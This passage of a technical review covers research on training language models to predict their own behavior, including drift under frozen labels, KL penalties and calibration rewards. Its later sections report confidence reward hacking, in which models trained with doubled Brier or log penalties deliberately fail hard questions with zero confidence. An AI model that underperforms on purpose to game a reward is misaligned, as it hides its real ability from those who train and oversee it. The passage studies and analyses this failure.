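| Model and training data | Gain in self-prediction | Gain of the outside predictor | Remainder | Passed the noise filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rates | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 | No |
| Gemma, rates | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 | Yes |
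| Qwen, rates | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 | No |
| DeepSeek, rates | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 | Yes |
| Gemma, deviations | +0.635 | +0.232 | +0.403 | Yes |
| Llama, deviations | +0.135 | +0.027 | +0.108 | No |
| DeepSeek, deviations | −0.143 | −0.101 | −0.042 | Yes |

The outside predictor's gains matter most for the question of decoupling. The frozen record gave no model any reason to become more predictable, but after training on rates, Llama, Gemma and Qwen became more typical and DeepSeek became less typical. These mixed results are what one would expect from a side effect of shared weights, which can go in either direction. An incentive to be predictable would have pushed all four models the same way, though not necessarily toward what other models do.

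For Llama trained on single replies, the remainder was essentially zero. Its self-predictions on DiscrimEval had improved, but only because its behavior had become easier for anyone to predict. Without the outside predictor, the improvement would have looked like new self-knowledge. The result is compatible with the advantage Binder and colleagues found, because they tested predictions of single replies, while DiscrimEval measures rates over many decisions. The evidence is also rather shaky, because the noise filter removed the DiscrimEval results for both Llama models in the table, and the results for the third are probably no more reliable.

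The positive remainders need similar care. DeepSeek's self-predictions hardly improved, so its +0.135 comes mostly from the outside predictor getting worse. Correlations also aren't additive, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough correction. Blandfort and Pawar call one such subtraction uninterpretable because the outside predictor's score for the Llama trained on deviations had fallen from 0.70 to 0.53 on another benchmark. The main evidence for a gain specific to the model comes from Gemma.

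The gains also didn't spread consistently to other benchmarks. Gemma improved on DiscrimEval but got worse at predicting its own sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user objects to a correct answer, with its correlation falling from −0.11 to −0.34. Blandfort and Pawar also showed the models the exact questions of PropensityBench, a test of harmful behavior under pressure, and asked for their rates. After training on rates, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.72, but Llama's fell from 0.51 to −0.13 and Qwen's from 0.68 to 0.42.

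### One reply and a general tendency

The training does not seem to have been too weak, because the models trained on single replies learned their own task very well. The table compares that task with forecasts of benchmark rates, which the models made either from a description of the situation or after seeing the exact test questions.

| Model | Accuracy on single replies | Correlation for rates, from a description | Correlation for rates, with the exact questions |
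|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

On single replies, all four models ended far above the 38% to 43% that always guessing the most common answer would score. Their forecasts of general tendencies barely changed. Conversely, training on rates improved forecasts of rates from a description, but did not consistently improve forecasts when the models saw the exact questions.

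Blandfort and Pawar suggest, as an interpretation, that when a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the reply it is going to give. Fine-tuning only has to connect that information to its prediction, which would explain why training on single replies works so quickly. In their view, no single pass through the network represents a rate over many situations, because the rate describes how the model would behave if someone ran it many times. Fine-tuning can therefore teach such a rate only as a memorized fact about a type of question.

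This explanation fits the narrow transfer well, but another result in the same paper is harder to reconcile with it. Llama, Gemma and Qwen predicted their gaps with correlations above 0.85 in 40 categories absent from the training data, which a list of memorized rates would not cover. Perhaps the new categories were similar enough to the old ones for those rates to carry over, or the models learned something more general about when they say "yes".

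They propose several tests of the explanation. One compares a single forecast for a whole set of questions with the average of separate forecasts for each question. If the separate forecasts do better, the difficulty lies in combining many cases. Another has the model write out its answer before predicting, which would show whether it can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted. The most direct test would look for the rates in the model's activations.

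Predictions based on the model's current activations can change when its behavior changes, while memorized rates stay as they were in the frozen record. If the explanation is right, outdated labels do the most harm to predictions of general tendencies, which developers care about most.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would this change your answer?* trains models on a harder kind of question, which comes closer to asking why a model did something. Each question shows a model its own transcript, describes an edit, such as renaming a function's parameters, and asks whether the edit would change the behavior. In one example, Gemma misstates the range of a small function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters have neutral names instead of "max" and "min".

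An AI investigator found unexpected behaviors and tested how edits affected them. The label was "yes" if an edit changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was 15 points or less. The researchers left out everything in between, then trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including some that started from a different source of prompts. Unlike the training on rates, this training also transferred to the earlier question of whether removing a hint from the prompt would change the answer. When the hint was the user's opinion, the untrained Qwen3-8B answered "yes" every time. After training, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the hint had mattered and in 9% of the cases where it hadn't. The larger model still rarely answered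 "yes", doing so in only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had mattered, up from none.

As far as the researchers could tell, the broader transfer did not come from a model's special access to its own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen's behavior, and did the same with data about Llama's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the transcripts, was also about as accurate as the trained models on new investigations. Another team did find an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in the narrower setting with hints. The researchers suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that the more varied task needs more data before they appear.

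The labels and the held-out investigations both describe the original models. The researchers don't report repeating the edits on the trained models, so the scores measure how well a trained model describes the original model. They acknowledge this problem, but report how much behavior drifted only for a variant trained with a penalty on changes in behavior. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently had side effects, because it degraded Qwen3-8B's ability to reason before answering. Measuring the behavior again after training might not have changed the scores much, since a predictor that relies on general knowledge of how models react to edits should predict the original and trained models about equally well. Rerunning a sample of the edits on the trained models would settle whether this guess is right.

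### Predictors that see only the input

Using a second language model as a control takes a lot of compute, and much simpler controls can be informative. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. The models learned the task from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had taken the models' success as evidence that they could monitor their internal states.

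Singh and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the numbers that represent the input before the network processes it, so the probes had no access to the model's internal states. In one experiment, the prompt contained a false statement, and the labels had three levels, based on how strongly the model's activations favored the true or the false answer. The probe received only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome".

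| Model | Strength of the | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | True answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | False answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | True answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | False answer | 42% | 50% |

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues constructed labels that still depended on the model's activations but no longer followed the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy dropped nearly to the level of always guessing the most common label, so they had apparently been classifying the text earlier.

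These results don't directly apply to fine-tuned self-prediction, and Singh and colleagues treat the experiments of Binder and colleagues differently. They accept that a model that predicts its own behavior better than an equally informed outsider has some access that the outsider lacks. But they object that the model may simply be simulating its own reply, which doesn't require it to represent its internal states as such. This objection hardly matters to a developer who only wants accurate forecasts.

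Trainers could still borrow the probe by fitting a small classifier to the same prompts and labels as the language model. If the classifier predicted the behavior as well as the model did, a high self-prediction score would not be evidence of self-knowledge. The probe would also help detect the side effect. If a classifier fitted to the trained model's behavior does better than one fitted to the snapshot's, the behavior has become easier to predict from the prompt alone, which entropy matching can miss.

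### Keeping the record up to date

The obvious response to drift is to measure the trained model and make new labels. Blandfort and Pawar describe a version of the repeated retraining discussed earlier, in which each round takes its labels from the latest model but restarts training from the original weights. A model whose behavior no longer changes between rounds would be an accurate target for its own predictions. They report only one round, after which Gemma looks close to such a fixed point, but nobody knows whether Llama's behavior would stabilize or keep changing.

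The number of model runs needed in each round depends on what the labels describe. A label for a single reply takes one run at temperature 0, but a label for a rate takes many, and with too few the label is mostly noise. In the study of prompt edits, the researchers used 10 responses per prompt for training and 30 for evaluation. The measured effect of an edit is the difference between two rates, so its typical error can be as large as 22 percentage points with 10 responses per prompt and 13 points with 30.

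Those researchers spent about $26,000 on the AI investigator for Qwen3-8B's 28,330 investigations. Another investigator did successful work for less than a tenth of that price. Updating the record should also cost less than building it, because trainers can reuse the edits and only need to sample the new model's responses. Some labels will flip or drop out when a changed behavior crosses one of the thresholds, and the new model may have odd behaviors that the old investigations didn't cover.

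Narrow transfer is harder to fix with more sampling. If training helps only with the kinds of behavior in the record, developers who want forecasts about long tasks with tools must first run expensive tests on those tasks to create the labels, which leaves less to predict. The results on prompt edits are more encouraging, since training on thousands of varied behaviors did transfer to new settings. But another model could apparently learn the transferred knowledge equally well from the same data, so a developer could get those forecasts from a separate model and leave the original model's behavior unchanged.

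## Fine-tuning experiments that hold behavior in place with a penalty

A developer who wants one model to both act and predict its own actions can try to limit drift by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss that grows as the model's behavior moves away from the snapshot's. Guo and colleagues trained models this way on frozen labels. The models' behavior still shifted somewhat, but their predictions shifted with it and ended up fitting the new behavior better than the old behavior that had supplied the labels. The team calls this introspective coupling.

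The finding matters because new labels are expensive. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* describes three options for training a model that changes as it learns to explain itself: make new labels constantly, make them occasionally, or keep the original ones and hope that the model's behavior doesn't change much. If predictions follow behavior without new labels, the third option is much safer than it seems.

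### The training loss

Each prompt contains a cue, such as a hint about the answer. The trainers ask the model how its answer would change if someone removed the cue. Guo and colleagues call the reply an explanation because it tells the reader whether the cue mattered. It is also a self-prediction, since running the prompt without the cue shows whether the reply is true. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(e\mid q)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

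where $q$ is the question about the cue, $e$ is the correct explanation of the original model's behavior, $x$ is an ordinary prompt and $\pi_0$ is the original model's policy. The left-hand part is cross-entropy, the usual fine-tuning loss, which is low when the model gives the recorded explanation a high probability. The other part is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

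$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same. If the original model takes action A 70% of the time and the trained model takes it 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.028 (with natural logarithms). The divergence rises to 0.78 if the trained model takes A 99% of the time.

The size of the penalty depends on the order of the two distributions. With the trained model first, the penalty in the 99% case would be only 0.31. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) uses that order, while Guo and colleagues put the original model first. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) argues that putting the original model first measures how much of its behavior the fine-tuned model has lost. That order seems better for self-prediction, because a model can make itself predictable by dropping its rarer responses.

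Because the labels are frozen, the penalty only has to deal with the side effect of shared weights. It can reduce this drift but not remove it. For a small change $\Delta p$ in the probability of A, the divergence is about $(\Delta p)^2/2p(1-p)$, which is flat at zero, so the penalty barely resists the first small movement. If learning the explanations pushes $p$ with a steady force $g$, the two balance at

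$$\Delta p\approx\frac{g\,p(1-p)}{\lambda}$$

Doubling $\lambda$ then halves the drift. In practice, behavior can also drift on prompts that the penalty doesn't cover.

### Scoring one hinted question

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with the line "Hint: A". The original model answers A when it sees the hint and B when it doesn't. After training, the model answers B either way.

| Model | Answer with the hint | Answer without the hint | Correct explanation |
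|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | The answer would change to B |
| Trained | B | B | The answer would stay B |

If the trained model predicts that its answer would stay B, the prediction is correct for its own current behavior but not for that of the original model, which supplied the labels. Guo and colleagues compute two scores over many held-out questions. Own-behavior match is the share of explanations that are correct for the trained model's current behavior, and original-behavior match is the share that are correct for the original model's. An explanation counts as correct only if it correctly states both the answer the model in question would give without the cue and whether removing the cue changes its answer.

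The two scores can differ only on questions where the models' correct explanations differ. On those questions, a model that had learned only its labels would describe the original model.

### Results on three tasks

The main experiments fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B separately for each task, with $\lambda = 1$. Before training, the model explained its own behavior correctly only 14% to 18% of the time, even with examples in the prompt. After training with the penalty, own-behavior match was higher than original-behavior match on every task, at about 88% versus 78.5% on the hinted questions. The table's last column covers only the questions where the two correct explanations differ.

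| Task | Cue | Behavior | Explanations that fit the current behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | A suggested answer | The chosen option | 79% |
| Reddit posts asking whether the poster was at fault | A system prompt that frames the story | The verdict | 82% |
| Harmless and harmful requests | A system prompt that gives the user's role | Refusing or complying | 63% |

The result for refusals is weaker, but refusals are also harder to measure. The researchers sampled a free-form reply and had another language model judge whether it was a refusal. Some disagreements between the original and trained models may therefore be chance differences between two samples, which would pull the figure toward 50%. The data also contained very few cases where removing the role made the model start refusing, and the trained model never learned to predict that outcome.

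When Guo and colleagues removed the penalty, the advantage reversed, and the models described the original behavior better than their own. They also drifted much further from that original behavior. During training on the hinted questions, the share of questions on which both answers still matched the original model's leveled off at about 86% with the penalty but fell to about 54% without it. Most of the drift without the penalty happened in the first 1,000 steps, almost entirely in the answers given with the hint.

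The team also found coupling on the hinted questions in Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and two other sizes of Qwen3. A penalty may not always be necessary, since the Llama model that Blandfort and Pawar trained on rates also predicted its new behavior better than its old behavior.

### How old labels can teach a model about its current behavior

A plausible explanation is that the model can match most of the labels by always describing its current behavior. If both answers are unchanged on 86% of the questions, this rule gets at least 86% of the labels right. To get the others right, the model would have to learn where the original model answered differently. Without the penalty, the rule may fit little more than half of the labels, so training would favor it much less.

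A model that has learned to predict its behavior by consulting its own policy can follow later changes in that behavior, as GPT-4o's predictions partly did when Binder and colleagues altered it after training. Training on labels from a frozen copy would then teach the model to consult its own policy, which may have changed since the copy was frozen, so the labels would not tie the model to the copy's behavior.

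Guo and colleagues used activation patching to look for such a connection inside the network. This method copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. They paired questions that had the same hint but led to different behavior and different explanations. They then copied activations at one layer and one text position at a time, and measured how far the answer and the explanation each moved toward those of the other question.

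In the penalized model, the copies that moved the answer most also tended to move the explanation most, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 in the unpenalized model and 0.20 in the original. This is good evidence that answering and explaining depend on the same parts of the network, although it doesn't prove that they use the same computation.

These figures are for the answer given with the hint, but an explanation also has to state the answer given without it. When the team repeated the test with that answer, the effects were about half as large. The correlation appeared only when they copied activations from questions where the hint mattered into questions where it didn't, and they could not explain the asymmetry.

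### How closely labels must match current behavior

The team hypothesizes that coupling emerges when the labels agree well enough with the model's current behavior throughout training. They tested this in several ways on the hinted questions.

The first experiment varied the penalty weight $\lambda$ across five orders of magnitude. Own-behavior match overtook original-behavior match at about 0.005 and stayed ahead at higher values. Behavior became much more stable at around the same point, as the hypothesis predicts. A weak penalty was therefore enough. However, because the labels described the original behavior, this experiment couldn't show whether the model had to stay close to that behavior or to the labels.

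To separate these, the researchers generated new labels at every training step, making a chosen share correct for the model's current behavior and replacing the rest with random wrong answers. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct, and both scores collapsed at 60% or below. At every setting, the trained models matched the original model's behavior only about half the time, so staying close to the original can't explain the difference.

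The 70% threshold probably doesn't carry over to other settings. When 60% of the labels are right and the errors are random, the right explanation is still the most common one, so an ideal learner would find it. The collapse must come from how this model learned under these conditions. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times their usual one here, because at the usual rate the noisy labels did little harm even when few were correct. The labels were also about the model's current behavior, so the experiment tests tolerance for errors more than the ability to learn from outdated labels.

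Another experiment replaced Qwen's labels with labels that described Llama-3.1-8B, while the penalty still held behavior close to the original Qwen's. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of the questions. Even when all the labels came from Llama, the trained Qwen described its own behavior better than it described either original model's. But the match between its descriptions and its own behavior fell from 88% to 69%, a large loss of accuracy in exchange for not having to collect Qwen's own labels.

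Agreement of 53% is well below the threshold from the relabeling experiment, yet coupling survived. The lower learning rate may be the reason.

The clearest evidence against the hypothesis comes from varying the learning rate. The gap between the two scores was absent at the lowest rate, 0.000005, and largest at the highest, 0.0001. Under the hypothesis, the gap should have closed at higher rates, because the model drifted further from the behavior its labels described. The researchers treat this as an open problem and suspect that several factors interact. In the abstract for a conference version, Guo and colleagues write that coupling occurs "only when" labels stay similar enough to behavior, but in the full paper they call this similarity "an important factor", which fits the evidence better.

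The size of the gap is also a poor measure of self-knowledge. With more drift, the two scores can differ on more questions. At high learning rates both scores fell, and original-behavior match fell faster. A developer should care more about own-behavior match, which was generally best at the usual rate of 0.00001.

The gap also depends on how many weights are trained. With LoRA adapters, the rank sets how many weights are added. When these adapters were used instead of full fine-tuning, the gap was absent or slightly negative up to rank 80 and appeared from rank 96. Smaller drift can't fully explain this. *Would this change your answer?* used rank 64 and found no advantage for models predicting themselves. Adapter size might partly explain that result, though the tasks also differed.

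### Did the new behavior become easier to explain?

Own-behavior match could have risen because the model's behavior became easier for anyone to explain. Guo and colleagues checked this on the hinted questions and found that the trained model's behavior was still spread over the possible combinations of answer and change in roughly the original proportions. Its predictions were also accurate both when removing the hint changed the answer and when it didn't, so it had not learned to say "unchanged" every time.

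The next experiment trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B to explain the trained model, with a penalty that held the copy's behavior close to the trained model's. The copy was right 78.5% of the time. The trained model had scored the same 78.5% when explaining the original model, so the trained model's behavior was apparently no easier to learn than the original's. The trained model was about ten percentage points more accurate at explaining itself than the copy was at explaining it.

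This check is useful but imperfect, because the fresh copy's descriptions also came to match its own behavior better than they matched its labels. Some of its errors may come from describing itself instead of the model it was supposed to explain, so the new behavior could be somewhat easier to predict than the 78.5% figure indicates. A small classifier or a model from another family would be a better test because its predictions would not draw on behavior so similar to the trained model's.

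*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's statements about itself agree with its behavior in another context. Training can change either the statements or the behavior, so this design does not aim to keep behavior fixed. Some trainers would welcome a change that makes behavior easier to explain.

### Predictions that follow other training

Developers usually train a model on many things at once, so Guo and colleagues combined the hinted questions with data that changed the model's behavior but contained no explanations.

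In one test, the additional data consisted of nonsense science questions with arbitrary correct answers, such as how to label an invented crystal. The model had to learn these answers because it couldn't get them from general knowledge. Its explanations of its own behavior were then correct 90.5% of the time on the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of the time on new ones. The new questions had no right answer, and the model nearly always followed the hint on them. To explain its behavior correctly on these questions, it had to state which arbitrary option it would have picked without the hint.

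A model trained only on the ordinary hinted questions explained this model's behavior on the nonsense questions no better than chance. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that predictions draw on the current policy, because neither general knowledge nor the old labels contain the answers.

Four other tests used more realistic data. The team combined the hinted questions with ordinary chat conversations or with warm, empathetic replies of a kind known to make models more sycophantic. They combined the refusal task with general web text or with blunt refusals of harmful requests. Behavior on the original task changed in all four cases, despite the penalty. Each model still described its current behavior more accurately than it described the original model's behavior, and more accurately than a model without the additional training did, so its explanations had changed along with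 its behavior.

The models mostly kept their general abilities. With chat data, scores on most standard tests stayed within about two percentage points of the original model's. The model trained on refusals and web text lost 6.7 points on a test of truthfulness and about 5 on grade-school mathematics. The team doesn't report a run on the web text alone, so these losses could come from either the refusals or the web text.

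### When trainers can skip new labels

These results support keeping a fixed set of labels in settings like the ones tested, but they don't show that fixed labels work as well as fresh ones. Only the relabeling test used fresh labels, and it had a different learning rate, so the two kinds of labels can't be compared directly.

Each model also trained on a single kind of cue and answered one fixed kind of question about it. Hints are an especially narrow case, with one known cause and one known effect. *Would this change your answer?* cites a method for making models' written reasoning more faithful, which gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on more general questions. All the labels also concerned individual prompts, so if Blandfort and Pawar are right that models can learn general tendencies only as memorized facts, coupling might not help predict how often a model does something.

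*Would this change your answer?* also tried a KL penalty, for a different reason. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits and penalized changes in its responses to ordinary chat, using 1% of the training examples. The divergence from the original model on held-out transcripts was only 0.03, roughly what results from storing a model's weights at 4-bit precision. The penalty also preserved the model's ability to reason before answering. It did not make the predictions more accurate, which the researchers think is unsurprising if the model relied on general knowledge rather than access to itself.

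These experiments suggest adding self-prediction after all other training is finished. The labels would then stay valid because the behavior they describe would hardly change. This argument doesn't require coupling, so it would apply even to a model that had only memorized facts about itself. But it holds only until someone trains the model again, when coupling would become useful.

### The cost of resisting change

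A KL penalty restricts changes that developers want as well as harmful drift. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this on algebra problems with scrambled symbols, where a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to between 30% and 38%, but fine-tuning with the penalty left it at its starting level of 0% or 1%.

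The penalty reduced performance much less when the new task didn't contradict what the model had already learned. Penalized models did slightly better than unpenalized ones on algebra with the usual symbols and on questions in Faroese, a language that was probably rare in their training data. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), models picked up unwanted behavior while being fine-tuned on a task. As the penalty got stronger, the same trade-off appeared.

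| Weight of the KL penalty | Misaligned responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

A narrower penalty restricted movement only along one monitored direction and only beyond a tolerance band. It cut misaligned responses to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. Trainers could use a similar penalty for self-prediction if they knew in advance which behavior was likely to drift, but they often won't know.

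Self-prediction training should avoid the worst of this problem because the penalty can apply to different outputs from the ones the model is learning to produce. Kaczér and colleagues penalized changes on the same examples that taught the new task, so the two parts of the loss conflicted directly. Guo and colleagues penalized changes in ordinary answers, not in the explanations that the model had to learn. The conflict returns if developers also want to change those ordinary answers. For example, they might train a model to follow wrong hints less often while the penalty pulls it back toward the original model, which followed them.

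The tests with additional training only partly answer this concern. The nonsense questions show that a model can learn new behavior on prompts the penalty doesn't cover, and the four realistic tests show that behavior can still change on the task it covers. But Guo and colleagues don't compare the same additional training with and without the penalty, so their results don't show how much of the intended change it prevented. Developers can avoid the conflict by finishing their other training first, or by using an adapter that they switch off whenever the model acts.

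## Reinforcement learning experiments with separate rewards for answers and confidence

A frozen record suits a model whose behavior should stay the same. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or factual questions is meant to make the model answer more of them correctly, so a record of its old success rates soon becomes outdated. Researchers who want such a model to state how likely it is to be right usually train the answers and the confidence together. If the reward for accurate confidence also trains the answers, the behavior term returns, and the model can increase that reward by changing how often it is right.

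In most of these experiments the model writes its answer before its confidence, so it can't base the answer on the confidence it states. Any distortion of the answers has to come through the reward or the shared weights.

### When failing on purpose pays

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly and reports that probability honestly. If it gets 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty $(q-a)^2$, its expected reward is

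$$p\,\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]-(1-p)\,p^2=p^2$$

The expected reward rises with $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. A nonsense answer with a confidence of zero gets a reward of 0.

A log penalty charges the model $-\ln$ of the probability that its forecast gave to what happened. The expected reward is then

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

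which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65. A sure failure at confidence zero still earns 0, so on harder questions it pays more than an honest attempt. Doubling the Brier penalty has the same effect below 0.5, since the expected reward becomes $2p^2-p$.

| Chance of success ($p$) | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and doubled Brier | Correctness and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
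| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The difference follows from the earlier Brier example, where the slope of the score in $p$ was $2q-1$, which is never below −1. Adding a correctness reward of 1 is just enough to keep the slope from being negative, since it becomes $2q$. With the same reward, the doubled penalty gives a slope of $4q-1$, which is negative at confidences below 25%, and the log penalty gives $1+\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which has no lower limit.

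Under the doubled penalty, a model with a 40% chance of success therefore gains only if it switches to failing every time and reporting zero confidence. Failing slightly more often does not increase its reward.

Tan and colleagues prove a test for any reward of this kind. Honest confidence must be optimal, and at the lowest allowed confidence a right answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong one. With the ordinary Brier penalty, right and wrong answers both receive 0 at confidence zero. With the doubled penalty, a right answer receives −1 at confidence zero and a wrong one receives 0, so the reward fails the second condition.

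Some joint rewards compare the confidence with a success rate instead of a single outcome. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) has the model answer each question several times and subtracts the absolute difference between its confidence and the group's success rate from the reward. With a large group, a model that reports its true chance of success $p$ incurs almost no penalty, so its expected reward is about $p$, without the $p(1-p)$ term that rewarded predictability. In a group of eight, though, a model with less than about an 8% chance of success does best by reporting zero confidence, and its expected reward is then exactly 0 for any chance of success in that range.

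### RLCR, a joint reward that favors correct answers

Damani and colleagues call the combination of a correctness reward and a Brier penalty RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They prove that honest confidence maximizes this reward for any given answer, and that among honestly reported answers the most probable one earns the most. More generally, let $\lambda$ be the reward for a correct answer and $S(q,a)$ the penalty. With honest confidence, the expected reward changes with the chance of success at the rate

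$$\lambda-\big[S(p,1)-S(p,0)\big]$$

For the Brier penalty, the bracket equals $1-2p$, so $\lambda=1$ is enough to keep the rate from going negative. A large enough correctness reward works for any bounded scoring rule, but no finite reward is enough for the log rule. The reward needed depends on the size of the penalty as well as whether it is bounded. Doubling the Brier penalty, for example, keeps it bounded but raises the required correctness reward to 2.

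Damani and colleagues trained mainly on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed none, one or both of those paragraphs. The model had to write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then a number stating its confidence. The table compares RLCR with a reward for correctness alone. Its measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by stated confidence.

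| Model and questions | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Calibration improved every time, though much less for Qwen3-8B, and accuracy always fell by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. The drop in accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes the best possible policy, not how close training gets to it.

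The experiments also tested the log penalty. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from a random source with five possible results and had to guess the next one. It could also give the invalid answer −1. With the log penalty, it learned to answer −1 with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier penalty, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the log penalty did not cause this collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%.

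In the best test of decoupling in this work, Damani and colleagues took the model they had trained for correctness and continued training it with only a Brier reward. When they applied this reward to the whole output, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 0%, because the model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero. Applying it only to the analysis and the confidence resulted in an accuracy of 62.0%. Both runs used the same reward and starting model, so the difference comes from which parts of the output were trained with the reward.

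The confidence scores from this restricted run were not very useful. Their calibration error was only 0.08, but their AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The run's average Brier penalty was 0.24, which a model would get by reporting 62% confidence for every answer. Damani and colleagues suggest that the correctness-trained model was a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other.

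### Confidence reward hacking on real questions

Tan and colleagues looked for deliberate failure on practical datasets. Most of their experiments trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, and the table gives its accuracy under six rewards.

| Reward | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, easy | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, hard | Ordinary HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
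| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 32.3% | 65.7% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 31.2% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and reduced log | 62.7% | 20.9% | 40.6% | 31.4% | 65.4% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, the model gave up on all DeepMath questions and on some HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed. On HotpotQA, it lost a larger share of its accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones. In one batch from the end of training, it answered one question normally in all eight attempts, with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. It wrote "Unknown" or something similar, with a confidence of 0, in six of the eight attempts on another question and in all eight on a third.

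This kind of selective failure is harder to notice than a collapse, because overall accuracy could still rise during training while the model stops trying on its hardest questions.

The thresholds predict where failing pays, but not whether a model will learn to fail. Accuracy on hard BigMath questions was only about 32%, well below the 0.5 threshold, yet the doubled Brier penalty hardly changed it. Two other models also departed from the pattern:

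- Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters declined to answer fewer than 1% of DeepMath questions under the same two rewards that made Qwen 2.5 give up entirely.
- Gemma 4 E2B declined 67% of the hard HotpotQA questions under the doubled Brier penalty but only 9% under the log penalty, although the log penalty makes failing pay on more questions.

Declining to answer also doesn't prove hacking. Under one of the safe rewards, Gemma declined 39% of the hard questions, about as often as before training. It was at least as accurate on the hard questions as the version trained for correctness alone.

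The reduced log penalty in the table is the log penalty multiplied by $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19. With this penalty, failing on purpose earns more than trying only when the chance of success is below about 1.3%. Tan and colleagues suggest removing this remaining incentive to fail by clipping the confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203. At a confidence of 1/203, right and wrong answers receive the same reward, so the clipped reward passes their test. This clipping works only because the penalty is also smaller; with the full penalty, trainers would have to forbid every confidence below about 27%.

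A safe reward doesn't guarantee good training either. The reward Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid passes their test, but Qwen 2.5 trained with it got only 22.6% of the medium DeepMath questions right.

### DCPO, with a separate reward for each block

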